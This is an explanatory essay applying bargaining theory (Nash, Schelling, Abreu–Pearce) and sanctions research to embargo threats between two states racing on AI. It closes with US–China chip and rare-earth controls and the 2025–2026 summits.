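In Nash's 1953 model, F's embargo is worth 7.5 units to F because an umpire compels F to impose it if the talks fail. Without the umpire, F could decide after the talks failed whether to impose it. On the same illustrative numbers as before, F would get 10 from the race without the embargo and 5 with it. The embargo could no longer win F a concession by then, so F would do better not to impose it. L can foresee this and has no reason to offer F more than 40. L's counter-embargo has the same weakness, since it would reduce L's own payoff by 6 units. If neither state can bind itself, neither threat is believed in this example, and the terms return to 60 for L and 40 for F.

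Nash's theory doesn't address whether a threat will be believed, because it treats threats as binding by definition. John Harsanyi told the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues that players in cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, reports Reinhard Selten's observation that this approach assumed away the question of how people commit themselves. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, replaced Nash's single round of demands with alternating offers, and also studied a version in which the sides cannot commit to their threats. Their results differed from the standard ones, which they could recover only by adding assumptions. They think the standard analysis had already relied on those assumptions.

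### Ways to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment the centre of his theory, arguing that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom. In an example from Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

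F needs a similar penalty, larger than the 5 units it would save by dropping the embargo. A law might provide one. Suppose F's legislature votes to stop exports of the material automatically if there is no agreement by June, then goes into recess until the autumn. F's negotiators can no longer prevent the embargo, and L knows it. The commitment can still fail through the third party. Schelling observed that the seller could offer the man who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. L could likewise lobby the legislators or wait for them to come back.

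A government can also make a threat believable by staking its reputation on it. Suppose L and F will negotiate again next year, and L will ignore F's threats then if F backs down now. By backing down, F saves 5 units today but loses the 7.5 that a believed threat would be worth next year. F should therefore impose the embargo if a unit next year is worth more than two thirds of a unit today. F has even more to lose if it sells the material to twenty other countries that are watching. This works only if L's reaction is in L's interest when the time comes. Myerson shows that this is possible when each side does best by treating a friendly partner well and a hostile one badly. A threat to turn hostile then needs no outside enforcer, because hostility is the best response once both sides expect it.

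Schelling thought that a threat is easier to believe if the threatener can divide it into small steps. For example, F could cut exports by 5 percent after each round of talks that made no progress. Each cut would hurt F only a little, and F would have an obvious reason to make the first few, as a lesson to the other side.

Delegation can make a threat more believable by giving the decision to someone with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because the insurer has to protect its reputation for the next accident. F could give an agency control over its export licences. The agency's director would lose the job if the deadline passed without a ban, and would not be accountable for the lost sales.

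A threat too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose can still be believed if it creates a risk of disaster that nobody has to choose. If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, nobody believes him. But if he starts rocking the boat, they could both drown without his deciding to do it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In treaty talks, L might refuse to slow its laboratories until F accepted inspections. If each month of racing carried a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would hurt both, the total risk would reach about 11 percent in a year without L ever deciding to cause one.

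Threatening a danger that both states would bear is a weaker tactic than it looks, because under Nash's formula an equally shared danger does not change the terms. L gains only if it minds the danger less than F does, or if only F can end it. Schelling therefore wanted the threatener to start a risk it could not then stop, because otherwise each side can wait for the other to back down. L's threat does not meet this condition, since L could slow its laboratories at any time and F would know that.

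Schelling also distinguished between threats that deter someone from acting and threats that compel someone to act. A state that wants to deter can wait for the other side to move, but one that wants a concession has to move first, so it often inflicts the punishment until the other side complies. Threats made to improve a treaty's terms are mostly of this second, harder kind. A threat to punish a later breach would be a deterrent.

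The same devices can bind a side to a demand, which could gain it far more than any embargo. If F could commit itself first to accept nothing less than 69 units, L would do better to accept the remaining 31 than to get 30 without a deal. F would gain 29 units by threatening only to refuse a deal. But L can try the same thing. If F has bound itself to 47.5 and L to 60, their demands exceed the total by 7.5, so they reach no deal and lose a surplus of 60. Schelling imagined bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each of whom may sign before the other's letter arrives. If both do, both want to escape their commitments, but they still disagree about who should give way.

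### Waiting each other out

F may also keep up an embargo because lifting it would reveal that F was never as stubborn as it pretended. Such reputations decide the outcome in Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model. Both sides make demands and take actions in every period, and rational bargainers imitate stubborn types. In the simplest version, each stubborn type always makes the same demand and takes the same action. A side that departs from its announced plan reveals that it is rational and ends up with what the other side has offered. Each side's only real choices are therefore to hold on or give in, and the talks become a *war of attrition*.

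In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. For F that rate is

*r* × (F's offer to L − L's payoff while waiting) / (L's demand − F's offer to L),

where *r* is the discount rate, which is the same for both. The top of the fraction is what L loses by waiting, and the bottom is what L gains if F gives in. F's reputation grows at this same rate, since the longer F holds out, the more likely it seems that F really is stubborn. The side whose reputation grows faster has the advantage. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so the slower side has to make up the difference by giving in at the very start with some probability.

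Suppose L demands 60 and keeps its embargo in force, while F demands 46.5, its Nash share when both states can threaten embargoes. The discount rate is 5 percent a year.

| What F does while it waits | L's payoff while waiting | F's payoff while waiting | Yearly growth of F's reputation | Yearly growth of L's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up its embargo | 4 | −3 | 38% | 33% |
| Leaves trade alone | 24 | 2 | 23% | 29% |

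With the embargo, F is the stronger side, even though it suffers too. Without the embargo, L is stronger, and F can expect only the 40 that L is offering. The best action while waiting is therefore the one Nash recommended as a threat, which hurts the opponent a lot relative to how much it hurts oneself. Demanding more would not help F. If F demanded 60 while L held out for its Nash share of 53.5, L's reputation would grow faster, and F could expect no more than the 46.5 L was already offering.

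Abreu and Pearce prove that holding out for the Nash share in this way works even against an opponent whose plan reacts to every move. How close a side gets to that share depends on how rare stubborn types are. If each government starts with a 1 percent suspicion that the other is stubborn, there is about a 45 percent chance that L gives in at once, and F can expect about 43 units. If the suspicion is one in a million, the chance rises to about 84 percent and F can expect about 45.4 units. A smaller suspicion helps F because the reputations have further to grow, so the difference in speed matters more.

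The result requires the two sides to sign an enforceable contract once one of them accepts. Abreu and Pearce mention treaties on trade and pollution as examples of bargaining in which each side's policies affect the other before they agree. But no court can make L deliver chips for ten years or make F forgo a training run. Without contracts, neither side can guarantee the other a share of future gains, and once both have shown that they are rational, almost any division is possible again. The theory therefore fits concessions that a state can deliver at once, such as a shipment of chips, better than promises of restraint. Abreu and Pearce's 2015 paper extends the reasoning to conditions that change during the talks, as when L's stockpile runs down, but this extension also requires contracts.

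### Why some threats get tested

In a war of attrition, unlike in Nash's model, the sides may carry out their threats. With a 1 percent suspicion on each side, L refuses to give in at the start 55 percent of the time. About half of those contests last a year or more, with both embargoes in force throughout.

Each government knows better than its rival how much retaliation would hurt it, and has a reason to lie about this. Schelling listed several ways to do so. A government making a threat can claim that carrying it out would do itself little harm. It can also act as if it wrongly believes this, or as if it wants revenge badly enough to accept the harm. The threatened government can pretend that retaliation would not hurt it. Both sides know that weak governments make the same claims as strong ones, so neither learns much from the claims alone.

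An example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how this leads to real embargoes. F threatens an embargo unless L accepts 52.5 instead of 60. L thinks there is a 30 percent chance that F is *robust* and could keep the embargo going, with little loss to itself, until L gave in, by which time L would have lost another 5 units. Otherwise F is *fragile*, and if L refused, F would drop the threat, accept 40 and lose 2.5 units of reputation.

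L should refuse if it thinks the chance that F is robust is below 60 percent. If every fragile F made the threat, that chance would stay at 30 percent and L would always refuse. If no fragile F made it, L would always give in, so a fragile F would want to make the threat too. In equilibrium, a fragile F bluffs two times in seven, which makes a threat 60 percent likely to be genuine, and L refuses three quarters of threats. A real embargo follows in 22.5 percent of cases. Both states would be better off agreeing at once on the terms they eventually reach, but L has no easy way to learn whether F is robust.

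A robust F would want to prove its strength by opening its books or warehouses to inspection. Schelling pointed out that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so a government that refuses inspection may look fragile. But L can also learn from the evidence where F is vulnerable. If F showed how long its stock of chips would last, for example, L would learn how long it had to maintain an embargo.

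### Do voters punish a bluff?

L tests fewer threats when the penalty for being caught bluffing is heavier. If a fragile F would lose 7.5 units instead of 2.5, L tests half the threats instead of three quarters. If the penalty were greater than the cost of the embargo, even a fragile F would carry out the embargo.

Many political scientists think domestic politics supplies such a penalty. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, describes the theory of *audience costs*, which holds that the public punishes a leader who makes a threat abroad and then backs down. One proposed reason is that people want their leaders' actions to match their words. The paper points out that the public should then also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and later enters it. By the same logic, a government that had publicly promised steady exports would find it harder to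 make an embargo threat believable.

The evidence for audience costs is divided. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes a literature that consistently finds that people of either party disapprove of leaders who endanger the country's reputation for resolve, though it asks whether this still holds under a president as unusual as Donald Trump and in a country so polarised. But Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in actual crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

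The historical record may understate audience costs, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making empty threats. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) makes this point but is still sceptical of audience costs. It argues that large majorities of Americans would prefer to avoid a conflict with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so a president who backed down would not look incompetent. Voters might similarly be relieved if a leader did not impose a threatened embargo that would raise prices at home, even if they disliked the broken threat.

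L's beliefs matter more than the real feelings of F's voters, because L has to think that F's leaders would suffer for backing down. L may misjudge a political system unlike its own, and Schelling suspected that democracies and totalitarian governments differ in how well public opinion can bind them. Audience costs also require publicity, which makes them awkward to use in confidential talks, though *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) notes that some researchers consider private threats at least as credible as public ones. At most, audience costs seem to make L somewhat more careful, so they are a poor replacement for Nash's umpire.

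### Making threats over AI

The more a state would lose by carrying out a threat, the less the threat is worth if believed, and the harder it is to believe. F would lose 28 units by cutting off all trade with L, so this threat is believable only if F would face a penalty of more than 28 for backing down, compared with more than 5 for the embargo on one material. A strike on a data centre might do the attacker little harm at first, but the attacker would also have to count the risk of war.

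Reversibility can make a threat more or less believable. A state can suspend chip licences for a month and then restore them, so its threat to start is easy to believe. Its threat to continue is harder to believe, because it can restore the licences at any time. Sabotage cannot be undone, so the saboteur cannot offer to undo it in return for a concession. Schelling favoured punishments that begin mildly and grow. He noted that a landlord who shuts off the utilities removes tenants more easily than one who threatens to evict them by force. A ban on new chips is similar, since laboratories can keep using the chips they have but fall further behind each year.

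For a threat to deter cheating, the threatener must also be able to see the cheating. Schelling advised attaching threats to visible deeds, even harmless ones, as when the law punishes carrying a weapon instead of using it. If L threatens to cut off chips if F "pursues superintelligence", the two governments can dispute what F has done, and after F cheats, both may prefer to conclude that it didn't. L would do better to attach the threat to something inspectors can count, such as chips in an unregistered data centre. New algorithms give inspectors far less to count, so threats against secret research will be less believable than threats against large training runs.

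Companies own much of what the two states would threaten to withhold. If F's exporters lose money from an embargo, they have reason to smuggle the material or lobby for exemptions, so L will discount the threat. A government that can ignore its exporters' losses can make a more believable threat, just as an agent who does not bear the losses can threaten more convincingly than its principal. Schelling observed that a threat cannot deter an opponent who is too weak to enforce its will on those it represents. If L threatens to retaliate for whatever F's private laboratories do, the threat can work only if F's government can stop them.

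## How much bargaining power do sanctions and embargoes give?

In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, L would lose 20 units from F's embargo and F only 5. For real states, these losses depend on what each buys from the other and how easily it could find a replacement. The economist Albert Hirschman argued this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s, Germany became the main customer of several farming countries in south-eastern Europe, while spreading its own purchases among them. Both sides gained from the trade, but ending it would have hurt any one of those countries far more than it hurt Germany, so Germany could threaten to end it.

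### Who depends on whom

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates how unequal this dependence is among 80 economies, using data on what 50 industries in each economy bought and sold in 2022. For each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, the model removes 90 percent of the trade between them, lets firms find other partners for 70 percent of what they lost, and follows the remaining shortages through the supply chain while prices stay fixed. In the median pair, the share of economic activity lost is 4.4 times as large for one country as for the other. Belarus would lose 14.2 percent of its economic activity in a break with Russia. In a break between the United States and Canada, Canada would lose 9.3 percent and the United States 1.0 percent.

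The larger economy is the stronger side in 94 percent of pairs, mainly because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. A smaller economy can still be stronger if it sells something that the other's factories need. For example, South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but Korea buys Australian fuel and ores. Each dollar of this trade lost would reduce Korea's economic activity by about $4.60 and Australia's by about $1.70. F's embargo on an industrial material works the same way. A trade surplus gives a country almost no advantage.

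In the earlier formula, a threat is worth half the difference between *h*, the harm to the other side, and *c*, the harm to the threatener. If two states could settle with money, *h* and *c* would be losses in dollars, not these shares. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's figures imply that a break with Canada would cost the United States about 0.24 percent of world economic activity and Canada about 0.18 percent. Because the United States would lose more, threatening a break would gain it nothing in a bargain over money. Shares are a better guide when the concession is political, such as a change in foreign policy, because its burden need not grow with the size of the economy. They also better indicate how long each government could hold out.

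A state can also have leverage over countries it trades very little with. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that many of the networks that connect the world's economies run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic or shut others out, which makes the hub a *chokepoint*. In 2012, for example, European Union rules forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

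### What a dominant state can demand

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state, or hegemon, that threatens to cut foreign firms and governments off from inputs it controls. In return for continued access, the hegemon can demand money, trade restrictions or political concessions. A target agrees as long as complying leaves it better off than losing access would. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what the target gets with access, before any concession, and what it gets without access.

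Such a hegemon can take much more than it would get under Nash's formula. If F could make L a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it could ask for concessions that would leave L almost 20 units worse off, compared with the 7.5 F gets by bargaining. But only the hegemon can make threats in this model. That assumption fits a foreign bank facing the US Treasury better than it fits two great powers that can each retaliate.

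*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. For example, a bank that would risk losing one American client might not risk losing access to dollar payments and its New York branch as well.

A hegemon can also choose whether to pressure firms or their governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains that a firm considers only what it would itself lose by complying, which may be far less than what the hegemon would gain. A bank may drop a foreign customer to keep its access to dollars, even if this harms its own country's diplomacy. Pressuring the government gives up some of this advantage, but the government may be able to influence firms that the hegemon cannot threaten directly.

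### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate comes from the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The book found that sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of about 200 episodes since the First World War. It scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender, the state imposing the sanctions, got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

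The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and thought several more were failures or ordinary trade disputes. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone. Her standard fits bargaining theory better, because a threat has value if it improves the terms at all. But neither count measures how much sanctions improved the terms.

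Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, built a dataset that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. They searched news archives for cases in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions to change another's policy, and coders recorded the outcomes from written summaries. Of the 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 did not go beyond threats. Nearly half were trade disputes. The success rate depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success, and on how one counts the 388 cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome.

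| Count | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | About 200 | 34% |
| Pape's recount of an earlier edition | 115 | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues: target gave in, at least partly | 1,412 | 27% of all cases, 38% of known outcomes |
| Morgan and colleagues: negotiated settlements also count | 1,412 | 41% of all cases, 56% of known outcomes |

Under the stricter definition, sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of cases when several states imposed them together, and in 31 percent when one state acted alone. Part of the reason is that it is harder for the target to replace several suppliers at once, but states may also find it easier to unite behind a demand that the target is likely to accept.

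The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). It records a separate outcome for each of a sanction's objectives. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that 455 cases aimed to defend human rights. About 40 percent of these were still in force, another 40 percent had ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. About two thirds of the finished cases count as successes, but that figure is probably too high because the coding relies on official announcements, and a government that wants to lift an old sanction has a reason to declare that it worked.

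### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out threats, so it misses some of the cases where economic pressure works best. Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they begin. If so, sanctions would mostly be imposed on targets that were always likely to resist, and most successes would come from threats alone.

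In 1976, for example, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, after the United States threatened to block finance for a reactor and to reconsider their alliance. Washington never had to carry out the threat, so a list of imposed sanctions would omit the case.

The data partly support Drezner's argument. When Morgan and colleagues counted settlements as successes, 262 of their 576 successes, or 45 percent, came at the threat stage. That is a large share but not the majority Drezner predicted. Of the 845 cases in which sanctions were imposed, 314, or 37 percent, were successes. Including threats raises the success rate only to 41 percent, because the wider count also includes threats that the sender dropped or that led to nothing.

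States also avoid making threats that they expect to fail, which makes economic pressure look more effective than it would be in the average dispute. Bhattathiripad and Veetil examined 36 decisions to start trade sanctions between 1998 and 2022, and calculated which side would have lost more from a complete break in trade. The state or group that started the sanctions was the stronger side in 32 cases. The United States and China, which are stronger than nearly everyone, account for 17 of the 36, but the others that started sanctions were also stronger in 16 of their 19 cases. The retaliating side, however, was stronger in only three of nine cases of retaliation. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a weaker state could gain by threatening a stronger one.

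The two kinds of selection push the success rate in opposite directions, and their balance may have changed. Felbermayr and colleagues find that before the 1970s, large states were slightly less likely to impose sanctions on much smaller states than on states of similar size, but since the 1990s they have been more likely to. They suggest that small states used to give in to threats, but that growing world trade made it easier for them to replace a hostile partner. Small states then resisted more threats, on this account, and large states had to carry out more of them.

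### Why leverage fades

A threatened state can build up a stockpile, find other suppliers, redesign its products or smuggle. Each of these lowers *h*, the harm that an embargo would do to it. Suppose that F's embargo would do 20 units of harm to L this year but only 8 three years from now, while the harm to F stays at 5. The threat's value then falls from 7.5 to 1.5.

| Years from now | Harm to L | Harm to F | Value of the threat to F | Terms (L, F) |
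|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 7.5 | 52.5, 47.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 5.5 | 54.5, 45.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 3.5 | 56.5, 43.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 58.5, 41.5 |

The harm falls by 60 percent, but the threat loses 80 percent of its value because F's own cost stays the same. If F also lost customers permanently, and its cost rose from 5 to 8, the threat would be worth nothing by the third year.

Each row of the table treats that year's harm as permanent. If L can foresee the decline, it will concede less from the start. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, harm that falls from 20 to 8 over three years and then stays there is equivalent to a constant harm of about 8.9, so in a permanent agreement the threat is worth only about 1.9 units today. The threat is worth more if the agreement is short or the AI race will soon be over. For example, if the race will be decided within three years, the average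 harm over that time is 14 and the threat is worth 4.5.

The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how an embargo's costs to both sides can change. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain. The Soviets bought more from Argentina and other exporters, and American farmers lost sales. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. States can also prepare for the next embargo. After Arab producers cut off oil supplies in 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, which now requires members that import oil to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports.

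Third countries often replace much of the trade that sanctions cut off. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by only about 24 percent, relative to its trade with other countries. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary diversion would explain. Felbermayr and colleagues cite figures showing that China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to nearly 75 percent in early 2023. Enforcement also varied widely among the sanctioning countries, with American and Canadian measures reducing trade the most and British and Japanese measures the least. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe the difficulty of coordinating across countries and government departments as a significant obstacle to successful sanctions.

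A little diversification can remove a large part of a supplier's power. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as its share of an input approaches 100 percent. In the standard formula for substitution between suppliers, losing a supplier with a share *s* multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − *s*)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>,

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can switch. If σ is 3, which is an illustrative value, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share multiplies the cost by about 4.5. With an 85 percent share, the multiple is about 2.6. Finding other sources for a tenth of the supply therefore removes more than half of the extra cost.

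Threats give their targets a reason to make this effort, so a state that uses its leverage often may lose it sooner. In the running example, reducing *h* from 20 to 8 improves L's terms by 6 units, so L would spend up to 6 on new mines and stockpiles, even if the embargo never took place. The two states together gain nothing from this spending. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, each country protects itself without considering the effects on others, and the world economy breaks up more than is good for anyone. A hegemon can therefore gain by binding itself to limit its demands, for example through an international organisation, so that other countries remain willing to depend on it.

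Felbermayr and colleagues, however, conclude that sanctions usually do large and often lasting damage to their targets, while the costs to senders are small and short-lived. But damage that would remain after the sanctions were lifted gives the target no reason to concede. The evidence of low costs to senders also comes mostly from large states that chose smaller targets. A follower that relies on selling one material to a larger rival may find its customers harder to replace.

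### Which demands succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sender wanted a modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner or compensation for seized property. The rate was about 30 percent when the sender wanted to change the target's regime or weaken its military, and about 20 percent when it wanted to stop a military campaign. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, economists in 1990 tended to expect that sanctions would force Iraq out of Kuwait within a year. Many political scientists doubted it, because they thought a leader willing to go to war for Kuwait would also accept severe economic losses. By 2022, almost no scholars expected sanctions to make Russia leave Ukraine.

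Sanctions plausibly succeed more often when they demand little, but this is less certain than the figures from Hufbauer and colleagues suggest. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, among sanctions with objectives unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy fail most often. This seems to contradict the pattern, but a specific demand may still be a large one, and the database leaves out targets that grant small demands when first threatened.

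A state threatening sanctions may demand too much because it doesn't know exactly how much its target can bear. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares such states to poker players who cannot see the other hand. Suppose F knows only that its embargo would cost L between 0 and 10 units, with every value equally likely. F makes one demand, and L grants it if the embargo would cost L more than the demand. Otherwise F imposes the embargo, at a cost of 5 units to itself. F's best demand is 2.5 units, which L grants 75 percent of the time. If the range were 0 to 40 units instead, F's best demand would be 17.5, which L would grant only 56 percent of the time.

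In this example, the stronger sender expects to gain more but succeeds less often, because it asks for much more. This could help explain Sechser's observation that powerful states, particularly the United States, have a surprisingly poor record of getting what they demand through threats. A low success rate is therefore not good evidence of weak leverage. For a demand of a given size, though, a more harmful threat should work better. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports earlier research, based on Morgan and colleagues' data, which found that threats of severe costs were far more effective than other threats.

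Rivals are especially reluctant to concede. In the model in Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, a state that expects frequent conflict with another is more willing to impose sanctions, but its target is also more reluctant to give way, since a concession now may weaken it in the next dispute. This favours asking for concessions that the target can reverse. If L grants F a year of export licences and F then asks for more, L can let the licences lapse. The sanctions datasets do not record whether concessions were reversible, so the support for this advantage is theoretical.

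A demand that L alone stop frontier AI development is large and hard to reverse. L could restart its laboratories, but it could not recover the lead it had lost. If stopping meant that F was certain to win the race, L would lose all 30 units it expects from racing, so it would rather lose 20 to an embargo. L would lose 35 if F cut off all trade, which is enough in principle to make L stop. But F would lose 28 itself, and L's loss would have to stay above 30 for as long as F wanted L to hold back.

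The closest precedent for a demand of this size is the demand that a state give up its nuclear weapons programme. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant when it depended on the United States for its defence. Pakistan depended on the United States much less, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 even though the United States had cut off aid over its nuclear programme in 1979 and again in 1990. Neither of the two leading AI states depends on the other as South Korea depended on the United States.

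Economic pressure needs to achieve less if both states would stop together, because L already gains from such an agreement. F's embargo only has to improve F's share of the benefits. An embargo could also win narrower concessions, such as notice of large training runs, a visit by inspectors to one data centre or a delay of a few months. F should ask for these early, while L still has no other source of the material.

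## What have chip controls and rare-earth controls bought in US–China talks?

Both embargoes in the running example have real counterparts. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and jet engines. Since 2025 each government has used its controls as leverage over the other, and in 2026 they also began making agreements about AI. These dealings are a rough test of the theory that terms shift in favour of the side with the larger *h* − *c*, the harm its threat does to the other side minus the harm the threat does to itself.

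### The standoff of 2025

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own tariffs to 125 percent and began to require export licences for seven rare earths. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), the two governments agreed at talks in Geneva in May to cut these tariffs. In August the United States extended its tariff cut to 10 November.

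Rare-earth exports recovered slowly. That spring, Washington had also blocked sales to China of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier export rules. It allowed both again in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets.

The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that would apply worldwide. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October.

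The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms the two countries agreed and does not mention AI. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept its heightened tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. China suspended its October controls, dropped its retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which the White House described as the de facto removal of controls that China had imposed since 2023.

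Rare-earth shipments from China to the United States fell short of what was promised. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the United States imported an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the restricted rare-earth compounds and metals from China, about 75 percent less than the average of 76.8 tonnes before April 2025.

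### The three summits of 2026

The Beijing summit in May mainly produced trade commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of American farm products, and a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. China also promised to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages, six months after agreeing to the general licences. The document does not mention AI or chips. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that after the summit the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but the American government did not.

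In Washington in September, the two governments backed a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. These include farm products, cosmetics, toys and small appliances, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). The governments also extended the truce, which would have expired on 10 November, by two months. Rare earths remained a problem, and the White House said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that work continued "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels".

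Both governments then moved to add controls. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts technology that is already public and does not cover access through websites and apps. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

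Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and announced no specific trade terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) predicts that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce will depend on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What they agreed on AI

The most definite AI commitments date from September, and none of them limits what either country may build. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents involving their models. They also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced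 models before release.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is much broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is also harder to interpret. A person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, and neither government could easily check whether the other was doing more than that.

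According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He said they "didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for keeping it under human control.

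Even an undefined guardrail was a change for Trump. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying before the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at that summit while Trump resisted them.

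### What each side's controls cost

China's rare-earth controls can do great harm because buyers have few other suppliers. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on US–China cooperation, puts China's share of world supply at roughly 70 percent. China's share of finished magnets seems to be higher, at least in some markets. India bought 85 to 90 percent of its imported permanent magnets from China in the three financial years to 2025.

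The earlier formula for substitution between suppliers shows how much this difference matters. With the same illustrative elasticity of 3, losing a supplier multiplies the cost of the input by about 1.8 if the supplier's share was 70 percent and by about 3.2 if it was 90 percent. The harm can also come quickly. In May 2025, a month after China introduced its licences, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

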